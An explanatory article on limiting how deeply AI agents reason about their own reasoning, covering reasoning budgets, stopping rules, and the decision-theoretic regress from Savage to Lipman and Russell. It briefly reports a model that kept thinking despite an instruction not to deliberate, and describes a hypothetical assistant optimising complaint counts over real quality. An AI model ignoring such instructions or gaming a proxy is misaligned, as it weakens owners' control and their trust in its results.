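# Limiting how deeply an agent reasons about its own reasoning

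## What can be capped when an agent thinks about its own thinking

Metareasoning is reasoning about reasoning. In artificial intelligence, the term covers an agent's choices about its own computation, such as which line of thought to follow, how long to pursue it, and when to stop and act. An agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions that serve a goal. Examples include chess programs, delivery robots, and newer assistants that run on a language model, which is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next.

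An agent that can examine its reasoning can also examine that examination, and so on with no natural last step, so something has to stop the series. Often a designer does this with a cap, a limit on reflection that comes from outside the agent or from its design. Caps save time and money. They might also make an agent safer, if an agent that reflects less is easier to predict. But that is hard to assess without knowing what the cap limits, because "depth" of reflection can refer to at least six different quantities.

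### Object level and meta level

Suppose an assistant is planning a week in Portugal by train. It drafts an itinerary with a morning train from Lisbon to Porto, a cellar tour at two, and a museum visit on Monday. It then checks the draft and finds that the train arrives only ten minutes before the tour. Next, it reviews its records to see how well its checking works, and finds that on earlier trips it caught clashing times but never noticed when a museum was closed on Mondays.

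Drafting is object-level reasoning, which is reasoning about the task itself. Checking the draft is meta-level reasoning, because the agent is reasoning about its own object-level reasoning. Asking whether the checks are reliable adds a second meta level. Reflective depth is the number of meta levels an agent uses, so here it is two. Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, also place a ground level below the object level. The agent acts at the ground level, which for the travel assistant means buying the tickets.

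In Cox and Raja's model, monitoring carries information up from one level to the next, and control sends decisions back down. The most basic control decision is whether to act now or think further. For example, a planner that always has a current best plan must keep weighing the benefit of more planning against the delay. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) applies the same split to language-model agents, with a monitor that watches the agent's progress and a controller that steps in when the monitor signals a problem. An agent can have the monitor without the controller, in which case the travel assistant might note that its draft relies on last summer's timetable but still book the trip.

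The line between object-level and meta-level reasoning can be blurry. Comparing two times in the itinerary is arguably still work on the trip, while asking whether the draft used the right timetable is plainly about the reasoning. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) separates the levels by what the reasoning is about. Deciding to identify a city, then list its volleyball courts, then count them is meta-level reasoning, while doing the listing and counting is object-level. A quick hunch that the draft looks wrong is also meta-level, since the distinction doesn't depend on speed or formality.

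Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no agreed definition of metacognition (psychologists' word for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking) as applied to language models, and many papers use it for plain rereading and revising. They also note that people can judge how good their own confidence judgements are, and that nobody has yet studied whether language models can. So although the travel assistant's question about its own checking is easy to describe, researchers have mostly not measured this kind of reasoning in real systems.

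### Chains of thought and reasoning budgets

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of processing layers, adds the new token to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in the transformer, the standard design, information from later layers can return to earlier ones only through the written text. A long enough calculation in which each step depends on the one before must therefore be carried out partly in writing. The working a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. OpenAI says in the guide to its reasoning models that this can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and it does not show developers the raw text.

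A reasoning budget is a setting that limits or directs how much a model reasons before it answers. Some budgets are stricter than others. For the Gemini 2.5 models, developers can set a number of thinking tokens, which Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes as a soft limit. Named levels replace the number from Gemini 3 on. OpenAI's effort setting "guides" the model. Claude Fable 5.2 takes an effort level and returns an error if given a fixed thinking budget, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

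OpenAI and Anthropic offer a hard limit on total output, which includes both the reasoning and the answer. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning stops there, so the traveller could pay for the reasoning and get no itinerary. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends that developers who are starting out reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

### Six quantities that "depth" may name

To make the assistant reflect less, its owner could limit the number of meta levels, the amount of computation, the rounds of critique and revision, the order of its beliefs about others' beliefs, how much it trusts its own reasoning, or how much serial computation it does between readable steps.

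Taken literally, a cap on "depth" limits the number of meta levels. With a cap of one, the assistant may check the itinerary but may not question its checks. This cap doesn't limit time or repetition, so the assistant may still check for six hours and go over the same Porto connection four hundred times.

Most products limit the amount of computation instead, in tokens, model calls, seconds or money. This is a poor stand-in for the number of levels, because thoughts at a high level can be short. "My checks tend to miss closing days" is at the second meta level and takes about ten tokens, so any cap loose enough to allow a decent itinerary has room for it. Limits in different units aren't equivalent either. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gave two agent designs the same limit on model calls, and cautions that equal calls need not mean equal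 tokens, delay or arithmetic.

In a self-critique loop, the model answers, criticises its answer, revises it, and repeats, so the number of rounds can be capped. A limit of two rounds can still allow a lot of critique, because a round can be one line or twenty pages and critique can also happen outside the loop. Anthropic observed that Claude Fable 5.2, at higher effort levels in a coding product, started subagents (separate model runs that take on delegated work) to review what it had done. The previous version did not do this on the same tasks. An owner who counted rounds only in the main conversation would miss those reviews.

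The order of beliefs concerns other minds. An assistant haggling over a room with a hotel's booking agent may consider what the agent will accept, then what the agent believes the traveller would pay, then what the agent believes the assistant has guessed about it. Each step adds an order. None of this requires the assistant to inspect its own reasoning, so a ban on self-examination wouldn't prevent it, nor would a cap on orders stop the assistant from rechecking trains. The two abilities may still be related. Liu and colleagues describe monitoring one's own mind and modelling someone else's as functionally similar, and cite work in which prompts for self-monitoring made language models better at modelling others.

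A cap on trust limits how much weight a conclusion carries, no matter how long the assistant spent reaching it. For instance, the assistant might have to ask the traveller to confirm any booking above €200, even when it is certain. One reason to want such a cap is that overconfidence in language models is well documented, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. The survey also reports that long reasoning improved models' performance but made them worse at assessing their own answers, which complicates the choice of cap. Shorter reasoning might therefore make an assistant's confidence better founded, but an assistant that reasons briefly can still be sure and wrong.

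That leaves the serial computation between readable steps, which happens inside the layers before each token appears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the longest such run opaque serial depth, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) later proposed a related measure. Removing all the written reasoning doesn't change the layers, so the assistant may still notice the tight connection in Porto without writing about it.

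### Three ways to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed count, such as two rounds of checking before booking. Anyone can verify from a log that the agent followed it. But the count doesn't depend on the trip, so a day out to Sintra gets the same two rounds as three weeks with a dozen connections. Dahal and colleagues make this complaint about the established methods for using extra computation, which fix the number of attempts, branches or revisions before it is clear what kind of work the problem needs.

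Under a cost–benefit rule, an agent keeps thinking as long as it expects the next computation to improve the decision by more than the computation costs. If another check costs ten cents and has a one in twenty chance of catching a missed connection worth €80, it is worth €4 on average and the assistant should run it. Once the chance falls below one in 800, the assistant should stop. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes the general approach of treating computations as actions and choosing them by their expected usefulness. It also points out that making this choice uses resources. In the example, somebody has to estimate the one in twenty chance, and that estimate takes thought, which leads to the regress.

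The agent built by Dahal and colleagues is a practical example of a cost–benefit rule. Workers do the task, while a separate controller updates its account of progress, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and assigns the chosen work. The controller weighs the steps by reasoning in words, without calculating a value for each. It may stop early with an answer it already has, and it must submit one when the budget runs out. With the model GPT-5.5, on a benchmark in which agents reconstruct programs, this design passed 71.5% of tests, compared with 63.7% for an agent that had the same workers but made each control decision in a single step. The comparison covers the whole control design, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the stopping rule alone. At small budgets, the overhead of the controller could hurt performance.

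The remaining method is to let the agent stop when it judges that it is done. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a model that "decides for itself whether to think and how much", with the effort level as soft guidance. This adapts the amount of thinking to the trip without anyone having to specify how bad a missed connection would be, but it also gives the owner less control. An instruction to answer without deliberating usually worked with Claude Fable 5.1, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. The agent can also stop too early because of the same oversight that made its plan wrong, as when an assistant that never thinks of closing days finishes without checking for them.

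### Three senses of "unpredictable"

An agent's conduct can be unpredictable in three ways. An outside observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do from what they know and see. The agent may be unable to foresee its own choices or failures. Or its conduct may vary between repeated runs, so that the same request on the same evening yields Porto one time and the Algarve the next.

An assistant can be consistent without being predictable to its owner. If it gives the identical itinerary every time, it has no variation, but it may still surprise an owner who has never tried that request before. Two assistants can also be equally accurate but differ in how predictably they fail. If each spoils one trip in ten, but one fails on every trip with a ferry and the other fails at random, an owner can learn to keep the first away from ferries but can do nothing comparable about the second.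 *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurements on this contrast.

Each of 15 models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, with five runs per task. The temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in word choice, was set to zero where a model allowed it. Consistency on each task was scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, even with the deliberate randomness off.

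Results on self-prediction were more mixed. The newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better than that of many earlier models. But on the general-assistant tasks, their ability to tell individual successes from failures had not noticeably improved, and in some of the most recent models it had got worse. Such an agent may correctly predict that about one task in ten will fail but be poor at predicting which one.

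### The two positions

Some argue that a cap makes an agent's conduct predictable, because each further step of reasoning is another point where two runs can diverge and another thing for an observer to follow. They add that an agent that isn't allowed to revisit its own standards cannot talk itself into new ones partway through a task. There is some evidence that runs diverge more with longer reasoning. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, the steady pull towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter between attempts, and calls the share due to variance error-incoherence. Across multiple-choice questions, coding and safety tests, models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned, even after controlling for task difficulty.

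The opposing view is that a cap only moves the unpredictability elsewhere. Google Cloud's documentation gives a small, literal example of relocation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget set to zero, the model returns no separate thoughts, but text that reads like reasoning may appear in the answer. The move can also be harder to see. If the travel assistant is forbidden to question its checks, it may err quite regularly, planning a visit to a closed museum every Monday, but it becomes hard to predict which trips will run into the fault it can no longer look for. *The Hot Mess of AI* also gives this view some support, because it reports that larger reasoning budgets reduced error-incoherence, although the room a model has to reason is evidently different from how long it happens to reason.

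The positions differ on what happens when someone tightens a cap. If caps make behavior predictable, tightening one should reduce the observer's surprise, the agent's own surprise and the spread between runs, or at least not increase any of them. If caps move the unpredictability elsewhere, a fall in one of these measures should come with a rise in another, or with new surprises somewhere nobody is measuring. That last possibility makes the relocation view hard to refute in general, so its defenders have to show in each case where the new surprises occur.

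## The regress of deciding how to decide

Suppose the travel assistant spends €5 of computation estimating whether its ten-cent check, worth €4 on average, is worth running. The estimate costs more than the check is worth, so the assistant would have done better to run the check without it. Perhaps it should first have considered whether the estimate was worth making, but that takes computation too.

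The regress rests on four premises:

1. Thinking has a cost, so an agent should not always think until it has found the best action.
2. A rational agent therefore chooses how much to think, by comparing benefits with costs.
3. Making that choice is also thinking, and it has a cost of its own.
4. The standard for choosing an action applies equally to choosing how to think.

It follows that the agent should choose how to make the choice in premise 2, then choose how to make that further choice, and so on. If it has to finish the series before acting, it never acts. If it stops early, its last choice doesn't meet the standard it applied to the others. A timer is enough to make an agent act, so the harder problem is justifying the stopping point. People stop at a finite point, and Lin (2014) describes the task as explaining what would make it rational to stop there.

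### A bet on a remote digit of pi

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage raised the difficulty as a puzzle about expected utility theory, which he had helped to found. In this theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by the probability the agent gives it. The probabilities must respect logic, so anything that follows from what the agent knows has a probability of one. Every digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so a rational agent offered $10 to name a remote digit must name the right one. Yet if computing the digit costs $20, guessing is more sensible, since a guess has a one in ten chance of being right and so is worth $1.

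In 1954, Savage suspected that treating calculation as an act to decide on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". He later asked whether the theory could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes, or whether that would "entail paradox", as he was inclined to believe. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, finds two problems: how to describe an agent that doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows, and how such an agent can compare ways of deliberating without falling into the regress.

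The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same journal issue, arguing that an agent can be uncertain about logical consequences. The gambler may treat all ten digits as possible, even though nine of them contradict the definition of pi, and rules out those nine by thinking.

Hacking gave the example of a scientist whose model is so complicated that solving it exactly would take too long. The scientist can instead estimate the answer by running the model many times with random inputs. Choosing between the methods takes ten minutes with a pencil, while the computation takes hours. Hacking concluded that one can account for the effort of thinking through a long string of levels and ignore it only at the last level, where it "gets rounded off".

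Icard agrees about the scientist but asks how anyone knows that the last cost is small in general. In the travel example, the €5 estimate costs more than the check it concerns. Hacking's reply works when costs shrink from one level to the next, but he gave no reason to expect that they always do.

### Lipman's construction

Economists often explain imperfect actions by assuming that the agent uses the best decision procedure, given the time and effort that thinking takes. This seems inconsistent, because if the best action is too hard to find, the best procedure may be too. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tried to remove the problem with a formal model in which an agent can regard something as possible even when logic rules it out.

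Suppose an agent receives $100 for action 0. It receives nothing for action 1 if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows the number, so which action pays more follows logically from what it knows, but the agent can't tell which one does.

Lipman starts with the set of actions, D₀, and the agent's uncertainty about them, S₀. Here D₀ contains the two actions, and S₀ contains the states "prime" and "not prime", which both look possible to the agent.

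He then adds the procedures that could resolve this uncertainty. A procedure begins with an action or a computation. If it begins with a computation, it specifies which action or further computation follows each possible result. One procedure is to test whether the number is prime, then take action 0 if it is and action 1 if it isn't. Taking action 0 immediately is also a procedure, so the larger set of options, D₁, includes everything in D₀.

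The agent may also be unsure about the new options. The test might take a minute or a week, and the agent's calculator might not handle 500 digits. This uncertainty goes into S₁. Reading the calculator's manual might resolve it, and adding procedures of that kind gives D₂. The manual may be hard to follow, and that uncertainty goes into S₂, and so on. Lipman requires only that adding an option doesn't change how the agent sees the options it already had.

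Lipman then asks whether this process can reach a description that needs nothing added. It would have a set of options, D, and a set of states, S. The states would cover all the agent's uncertainty about the options, and the options would include every procedure the agent could use to learn about the states. He calls this a fixed point because another round of the construction leaves it unchanged.

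### Why the finite levels are not enough

The collection of all the finite levels is an obvious candidate, but it leaves out some procedures. The states cover the uncertainty about every option in the collection, because each option entered at some level n. However, a procedure that runs a computation about S₀, then one about S₁, then one about S₂, and never stops uses information from every level. It therefore belongs to no single Dₙ and becomes available only once all the levels are in place.

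Banning endless procedures doesn't solve the problem, as Lipman shows with another example, a procedure that never runs more than two computations. The first computation can return any whole number. If it returns 1, the procedure continues with a question about S₁; if it returns 2, with a question about S₂; and so on. Each run is short, but the procedure as a whole includes questions about every level.

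Lipman therefore continues past the finite levels, using the ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Level ω collects everything from the finite levels. Level ω + 1 adds the procedures that draw on all the finite levels and the uncertainty about those procedures, and the construction continues from there.

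The regress eventually settles because procedures are limited in size. A procedure has a limited number of possible histories (sequences of computations and their results) because each computation can return only a limited number of different results. Lipman also assumes a limit on how many levels one computation can draw on. Without some limit on computations, there would be no fixed point, because there would always be more procedures than states to describe them.

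Some ordinals are so high that no sequence of lower ordinals within these limits can reach them. Any procedure that draws on levels below such an ordinal therefore already belongs to one of those levels, so going higher adds no new options. If results are finite strings of text and each computation draws on finitely many levels, the first uncountable ordinal is high enough.

The fixed point represents the agent's whole view of its situation, including every way it has of improving that view. Lipman argues that the agent must then choose whatever looks best to it, because nothing could explain why it would choose anything else. Economists can therefore consistently assume that a limited agent uses the "optimal" procedure, but "optimal" here only means that the procedure looks best to the agent, and the agent may be badly wrong.

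The levels are steps that the modeller takes to describe the agent completely, and the agent itself doesn't go through them. The agent in the example looks at the number, perhaps uses the calculator, and picks an action. In Lipman's model, the agent has a "gut-level" view of its options before any computation, and the regress stops in practice because the agent can always act on that view without computing. The theorem establishes that a consistent description of such an agent exists, but Lipman points out that the proof gives no method for constructing it. The model also takes the gut-level view as given, so it can't be used to judge whether that view is any good.

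### When each level overrules the one below

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that it is absurd to think intelligent action must come from intelligent planning, because that planning would need intelligent planning of its own, and so on without end. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite regress can be harmless. For example, game theorists routinely assume that players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on forever. Mongin considers a regress of decisions harmless if the recommendation stays the same after some level, and vicious if it keeps changing.

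He illustrates the vicious kind with a simplified model adapted from his 1988 paper with Bernard Walliser. A firm chooses how much to produce at each wage rate. It employs programmers to work out the best amount and pays them the same wage. The first calculation ignores the programmers' pay. A second includes that pay but ignores its own cost, which enters only in a third, and so on, so that no calculation ever includes its own cost.

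Suppose also that a rule costs more to run when it contains more distinct decisions. At the first level, the best rule might be to produce 400 units when wages are low and 300 when they are high. If wages are low today, the firm would do better at the second level with the fixed rule "produce 400", which gives the same output at less cost. But "use the fixed rule for 400 when wages are low and the fixed rule for 300 when they are high" also contains two decisions, so the third level replaces it for the same reason. The recommendations keep changing from level to level unless the best output is the same at every wage.

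Mongin calls a principle reflectively coherent if it gives the same answer whether the agent applies it to the circumstances alone or also to its own use of the principle. He concludes that optimising can fail this test and so can be irrational. He presents this as an argument, not an impossibility theorem. The argument depends on the assumptions about cost, and he grants that the regress would change completely if the wage didn't affect costs at every level.

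Lipman found the 1988 paper after finishing his own and described its approach and conclusions as quite different. The results are compatible, though, because they answer different questions. Lipman asks whether a complete description of the agent's options exists, and he assumes that choosing among them uses no resources. Mongin assumes that choosing does use resources and asks whether the choice stays the same. A list of options can be complete even if an agent that has to use resources to search it would keep changing its mind.

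In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) object to metareasoning as a formal account of limited agents. An agent that lacks the resources to search for the policy π with the highest utility U(π) might instead maximise U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is a penalty for the resources used to evaluate the policy. But this difference is another function to maximise, and evaluating it takes resources that the agent has left out. Accounting for those resources adds another level of reasoning, which uses resources of its own. They add that the problem at each level is typically harder than the one below. This is clear when the agent wants an exact solution, because it has to deal with both U and C.

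They conclude that an agent can use metareasoning but can't fully grasp its own resources for deliberation. In their alternative, the agent tries to maximise utility, U, until it runs out of resources at a point it didn't foresee. Its choice looks to an observer like a deliberate compromise between utility and resource use, even though the agent never weighed the two.

Reasoning at higher levels can be much easier if the agent accepts a rough answer. Icard simulated agents that choose an action by drawing random samples from a model of the world. Each sample carried a penalty, which varied from problem to problem. Seven agents each drew a fixed number of samples, from one to nine. Another agent looked up its number in a five-entry table, ranging from one sample when the penalty was high to 15 when it was low.

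Across 100,000 runs, the best of the fixed agents drew two or three samples and had an average payoff of 67.4. The agent with the table averaged 68.5, even though Icard deducted as much for using the table as for drawing a full sample. A crude meta level therefore improved the average payoff in this simulation, even after that deduction. But Icard wrote the table in advance and deducted nothing for the work of writing it.

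### Leaving the top level unexamined

One answer to the regress is to accept that the top level won't be optimal. Loui (2013) takes this approach in *Defeasible Decisions* to what he calls Hamlet's problem, which is how to tell when one has thought enough. He allows metareasoning without requiring it, and says that at some level "one has to take one's chances". He also doubts that "optimal" means much for an analysis that one could extend forever. In his view, a poor analysis matters less if the agent is about to revise it anyway.

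That last point holds for a planner that is still revising its plan, but not for a travel assistant that has just bought a non-refundable ticket. Accepting a suboptimal top level also doesn't show how far from optimal it is. Loui relies on a calculation made in advance to separate good strategies from bad ones. The designer still has to decide how long to work on the strategy, so the regress doesn't end, but the cost becomes easier to ignore. A designer who spends €1,000 on a stopping rule for a million trips adds a tenth of a cent to each, which Hacking could reasonably round off.

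Icard sketches a top level of this kind. The agent has a monitor with only two outputs, "think" and "act", and consults it at the start and after every thought. The monitor responds reflexively to a few simple cues, such as how much is at stake. Whenever it outputs "think", the agent may think about anything, including how to think about its own thinking, so the design sets no limit on the number of meta levels. Icard leaves testing such agents to future work.

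The other answer treats the top level as a boundary that the agent doesn't question. An agent can compare some of its procedures with alternatives, but not all of them, because it needs some procedure to make the comparisons. If it tests that procedure, whatever it uses for the test becomes the new boundary. Suppose the travel assistant tries several ways of checking itineraries and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints. It has tested its way of checking, but not its practice of counting complaints. Travellers rarely complain about missing a festival they never heard of, so the assistant may get better at avoiding complaints without learning to look for festivals.

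Every finite agent almost certainly has such a boundary, but this doesn't justify trusting it, because it is the least tested part of the agent and everything else depends on it. The agent could try to end the regress by having the top procedure judge itself, but an assistant that evaluates complaint-counting by counting complaints will probably conclude that it works well. The assistant's owner is better placed to check the method and could, for instance, survey travellers about what they missed. This is easier if the boundary stays in one place, which is one reason to prefer a fixed cap.

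### A finite cap in Lipman's model

A cap on meta levels stops Lipman's construction at some Dₙ. The agent is still uncertain about the procedures in Dₙ but can no longer reduce that uncertainty, so it has to judge them by gut feeling. The cap is harmless only if the agent has no such uncertainty or if reducing it wouldn't be worth the effort. Lipman considers assuming that uncertainty ends after finitely many levels, but rejects this as far too strong, because the model represents the limits of the agent's rationality as uncertainty about procedures.

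An example with invented prices shows what a cap can do. Suppose the agent thinks the 500-digit number is as likely to be prime as not, so either action is worth $100 on average. Testing the number first would raise the average to $150, before the cost of the test. The test costs $10 or $70, depending on the calculator, and the agent considers these equally likely. For $5, it can read the manual to find out which.

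With a cap at D₁, the agent may run the test but not read the manual. It expects the test to cost $40 and leave it with $110, so it always runs the test. With D₂ available, it reads the manual and runs the test only if it is cheap.

| Average payoff | Test costs $10 | Test costs $70 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at D₁ | $140 | $80 | $110 |
| D₂ available | $135 | $95 | $115 |

In this example, the cap makes the agent's actions easier to predict, since an observer who knows nothing about the calculator can be sure that the agent will run the test. But it makes the agent's payoff harder to predict, because the payoff now differs by $60 between the two cases instead of $40. If the manual cost $15, neither agent would read it, and the cap would make no difference.

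Even a strict limit on how many computations an agent may run doesn't limit the level of the questions it can ask. An agent allowed only one computation can use it for a question about S₀ or for one about S₇. Lipman's results imply that the finite levels are enough if computations have finitely many possible results, procedures have a limited number of steps, and each computation draws on finitely many levels. Every procedure then belongs to some finite level, but no single level contains them all.

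Mongin describes a capped routine that optimises up to level n and, at every higher level, endorses the level below. Its recommendations settle immediately, so it is reflectively coherent, whereas full optimisation may not be. He warns that it may also be grossly inefficient. An agent with such a cap would have stable recommendations, but their stability alone is not evidence that they are good.

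Removing the cap wouldn't remove all the agent's uncertainty either. Lipman notes that even at the fixed point, where the agent has every available way of learning about its options, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

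## Working out when another thought is worth its cost

In work published around 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald based the cost–benefit rule for stopping on a formal quantity called the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a decision from a further computation minus its cost. The agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

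*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea of choosing computations by decision theory to 1968, when James Matheson noted that the theory applies to them and the statistician I. J. Good proposed using it to control search in chess. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013, first presented in 1987) distinguishes what an agent learns about its problem by computing from the cost of doing so. For a doctor who uses a diagnostic program, the costs include the delay and any difficulty in understanding why the program recommends a treatment.

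### Thinking as a series of decisions

Suppose an agent has to choose between option A, which is worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. B is worth 8 on average, so an agent that acts at once takes A and gets 10. If the agent first works out what B is worth, it takes B when the answer is 16 and A when the answer is 0, which gives it 13 on average. The computation raises the agent's average payoff by 3, so its value is 3 minus its cost.

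The whole gain comes from cases where the agent changes its choice. If A were worth 17, the agent would take A whatever it learned about B, so the same computation would gain nothing. In *Metareasoning in uncertain environments*, Godara, Aléman and Yu (2024) prove a version of this for a class of repeated gambling tasks, where an optimal agent computes only if the result can change its choice.

Hay and colleagues describe this kind of thinking as a decision process of its own, one level above the choice between A and B. It has four parts:

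- The states are the agent's possible beliefs, such as "B is worth 0 or 16" and "B is worth 16".
- The actions are the computations, plus one action that stops the thinking.
- Each computation moves the agent from one belief to another, with probabilities that follow from what it believes already.
- Each computation has a cost, and stopping pays the expected value of whichever option then looks best.

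A policy for this process specifies what to do in every state of belief. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected payoff after costs.

### Whether the stakes shrink at higher levels

Now suppose the cost of working out B's value is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and the agent doesn't know which. The average cost of 3 cancels the gain of 3, so the agent expects 10 whether it computes or not. If it can learn the cost first, it computes when the cost is 1, which leaves it with 12 on average, and takes A immediately when the cost is 5, which leaves it with 10. That averages 11, so learning the cost gains 1, compared with the gain of 3 from working out B's value one level down.

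Hacking would be right to round off the higher levels if the stakes always fell like this, but they may barely fall. In this example they can't rise. The agent can always take A for 10, and even a perfectly informed agent that thinks for free averages only 13, so no level can offer more than 3. But suppose the computation is free 99 times in 100 and costs 1,000 the other time. Its average cost is then 10, so an agent that can't find out the cost should skip the computation. Learning the cost first gains 2.97 on average.

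The limit of 3 also holds only if the agent is free to skip the computation. With these costs, an agent designed to compute B's value every time ends up with 3 on average, and it would gain 9.97 if it could learn the cost first and then choose whether to skip. So when the lower level works badly, more can be at stake one level up than at the lower level itself.

The stakes needn't shrink as the agent keeps thinking at one level, either. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, but the agent doesn't know which. It can simulate the second option for a small fee. If the fee is low enough, the best policy keeps simulating as long as the numbers of successes and failures are equal or differ by one. Whenever the numbers are equal again, the agent believes what it believed at the start, so another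 simulation is as worthwhile as the first, no matter how much money it has already spent. The agent therefore has a small chance of spending more on deciding than the decision was worth.

Hay and colleagues prove, though, that an optimal agent's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information (what the agent would gain from knowing everything relevant) divided by the cost of one computation. If perfect information is worth 3 and each computation costs 0.1, the average can't exceed 30. Some problems also have a strict maximum number of computations. Suppose a success is worth 1, one option has a known success rate, and the other's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An optimal agent then never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each. At a cost of 0.01, the maximum is 22.

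### Looking one step ahead

To find the exact value of a computation, the agent has to consider everything it might compute afterwards. A common shortcut is the myopic estimate, which values each computation as if the agent had to act straight after it. This works well when each computation helps less than the one before, but it fails when two computations help only together.

For example, suppose option B is a route that combines a ferry and a bus. Each runs on either its summer or its winter timetable, independently and with equal probability. The route is worth 16 if the timetables match and 0 if they don't, and each lookup subtracts 1. Looking up only one timetable leaves the chance of a match at one half, so the assistant would still choose A, and the myopic value of either lookup is −1. A myopic assistant therefore looks up neither and gets 10 from A, while one that looks up both gets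 13 on average, or 11 after subtracting 2 for the lookups.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic policy would compute, the optimal policy would too. The myopic policy may therefore stop too early, but it never continues when it should stop. It can also choose the wrong computation. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*. A robot reaches a gap equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth nothing. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it has to be certain what the gap is before it goes down or jumps.

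If the robot has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because a "yes" proves that the gap is a staircase. This test is worth 1/3 on average. If the robot has time for two tests, it should start by dropping a small object and listening for it to land. That test can never identify the gap on its own, so its myopic value is zero, but the result determines which test the robot should run next. Starting this way is worth 5/12, while starting with either of the other tests is worth only 1/3.

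An agent can also learn a better estimate from experience. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that the benefit of further thinking usually lies between the myopic estimate and the value of perfect information. Its method estimates the value of computation as a weighted mixture of such quantities, minus a weighted penalty for computing, and adjusts the weights by trial and error. In one test, an agent predicted which of two outcomes would occur and could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. The learned policy did 20.3% better on average than the myopic one and was never more than 5.2% worse than the optimum.

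### How hard metareasoning can be

Training in that experiment took 500 rounds of 2,500 practice decisions each, for a problem with only two outcomes. Larger problems quickly become impractical to solve exactly. In the model that Godara and colleagues use, each state includes both the agent's progress in planning and its beliefs about the world, and the number of states grows exponentially.

Conitzer and Sandholm use standard complexity classes to measure the difficulty of three problems that most metareasoning systems have to handle in some form. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one takes far longer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and an NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory,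 however long it takes.

The first problem is how to divide a fixed amount of thinking time among several tasks. For instance, a newspaper company might have until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computation, the best plan is to spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, the best plan is instead to spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete even if the company knows exactly what each hour would achieve. It becomes tractable if every extra hour on a city helps no more than the previous one, but algorithms often violate this condition because they have a set-up phase during which nothing improves.

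Another problem is deciding which options to examine before choosing one. This is NP-hard even when the agent can examine each option only once and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. The robot at the gap faces the remaining problem, choosing a limited number of tests to find out what situation it is in. This is PSPACE-hard in general, and still NP-hard when the true situation determines the result of every test.

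These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, and Conitzer and Sandholm do not present them as an argument against metareasoning. They suggest looking for approximations and easier special cases. They also suggest using "meta-metareasoning" to control the metareasoning, which would add another level to the regress.

### Choosing the program in advance

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian avoid that step by having the designer look for the best program instead of the best computations for each decision, which may take longer to find than the decision allows. Given a machine M and a set of environments E, with a probability for each environment, they write V(l, M, E) for the average utility of running program l on M. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher V.

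A bounded optimal program always exists when the number of possible programs is finite. A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score under tournament rules. That program may use a crude rule of thumb to stop thinking, without any calculation to justify stopping. Bounded optimality concerns how well the program actually performs, whereas Lipman's fixed point describes how procedures look to the agent.

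The designer now does most of the work, and has to specify the environments and their probabilities, the utility of each outcome, and the machine. The designer then has to propose a method for constructing the program and prove that the method produces the best one. Russell and Subramanian do this for a mail sorter that reads the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. The sorter has several reading procedures, and the slower ones are more accurate.

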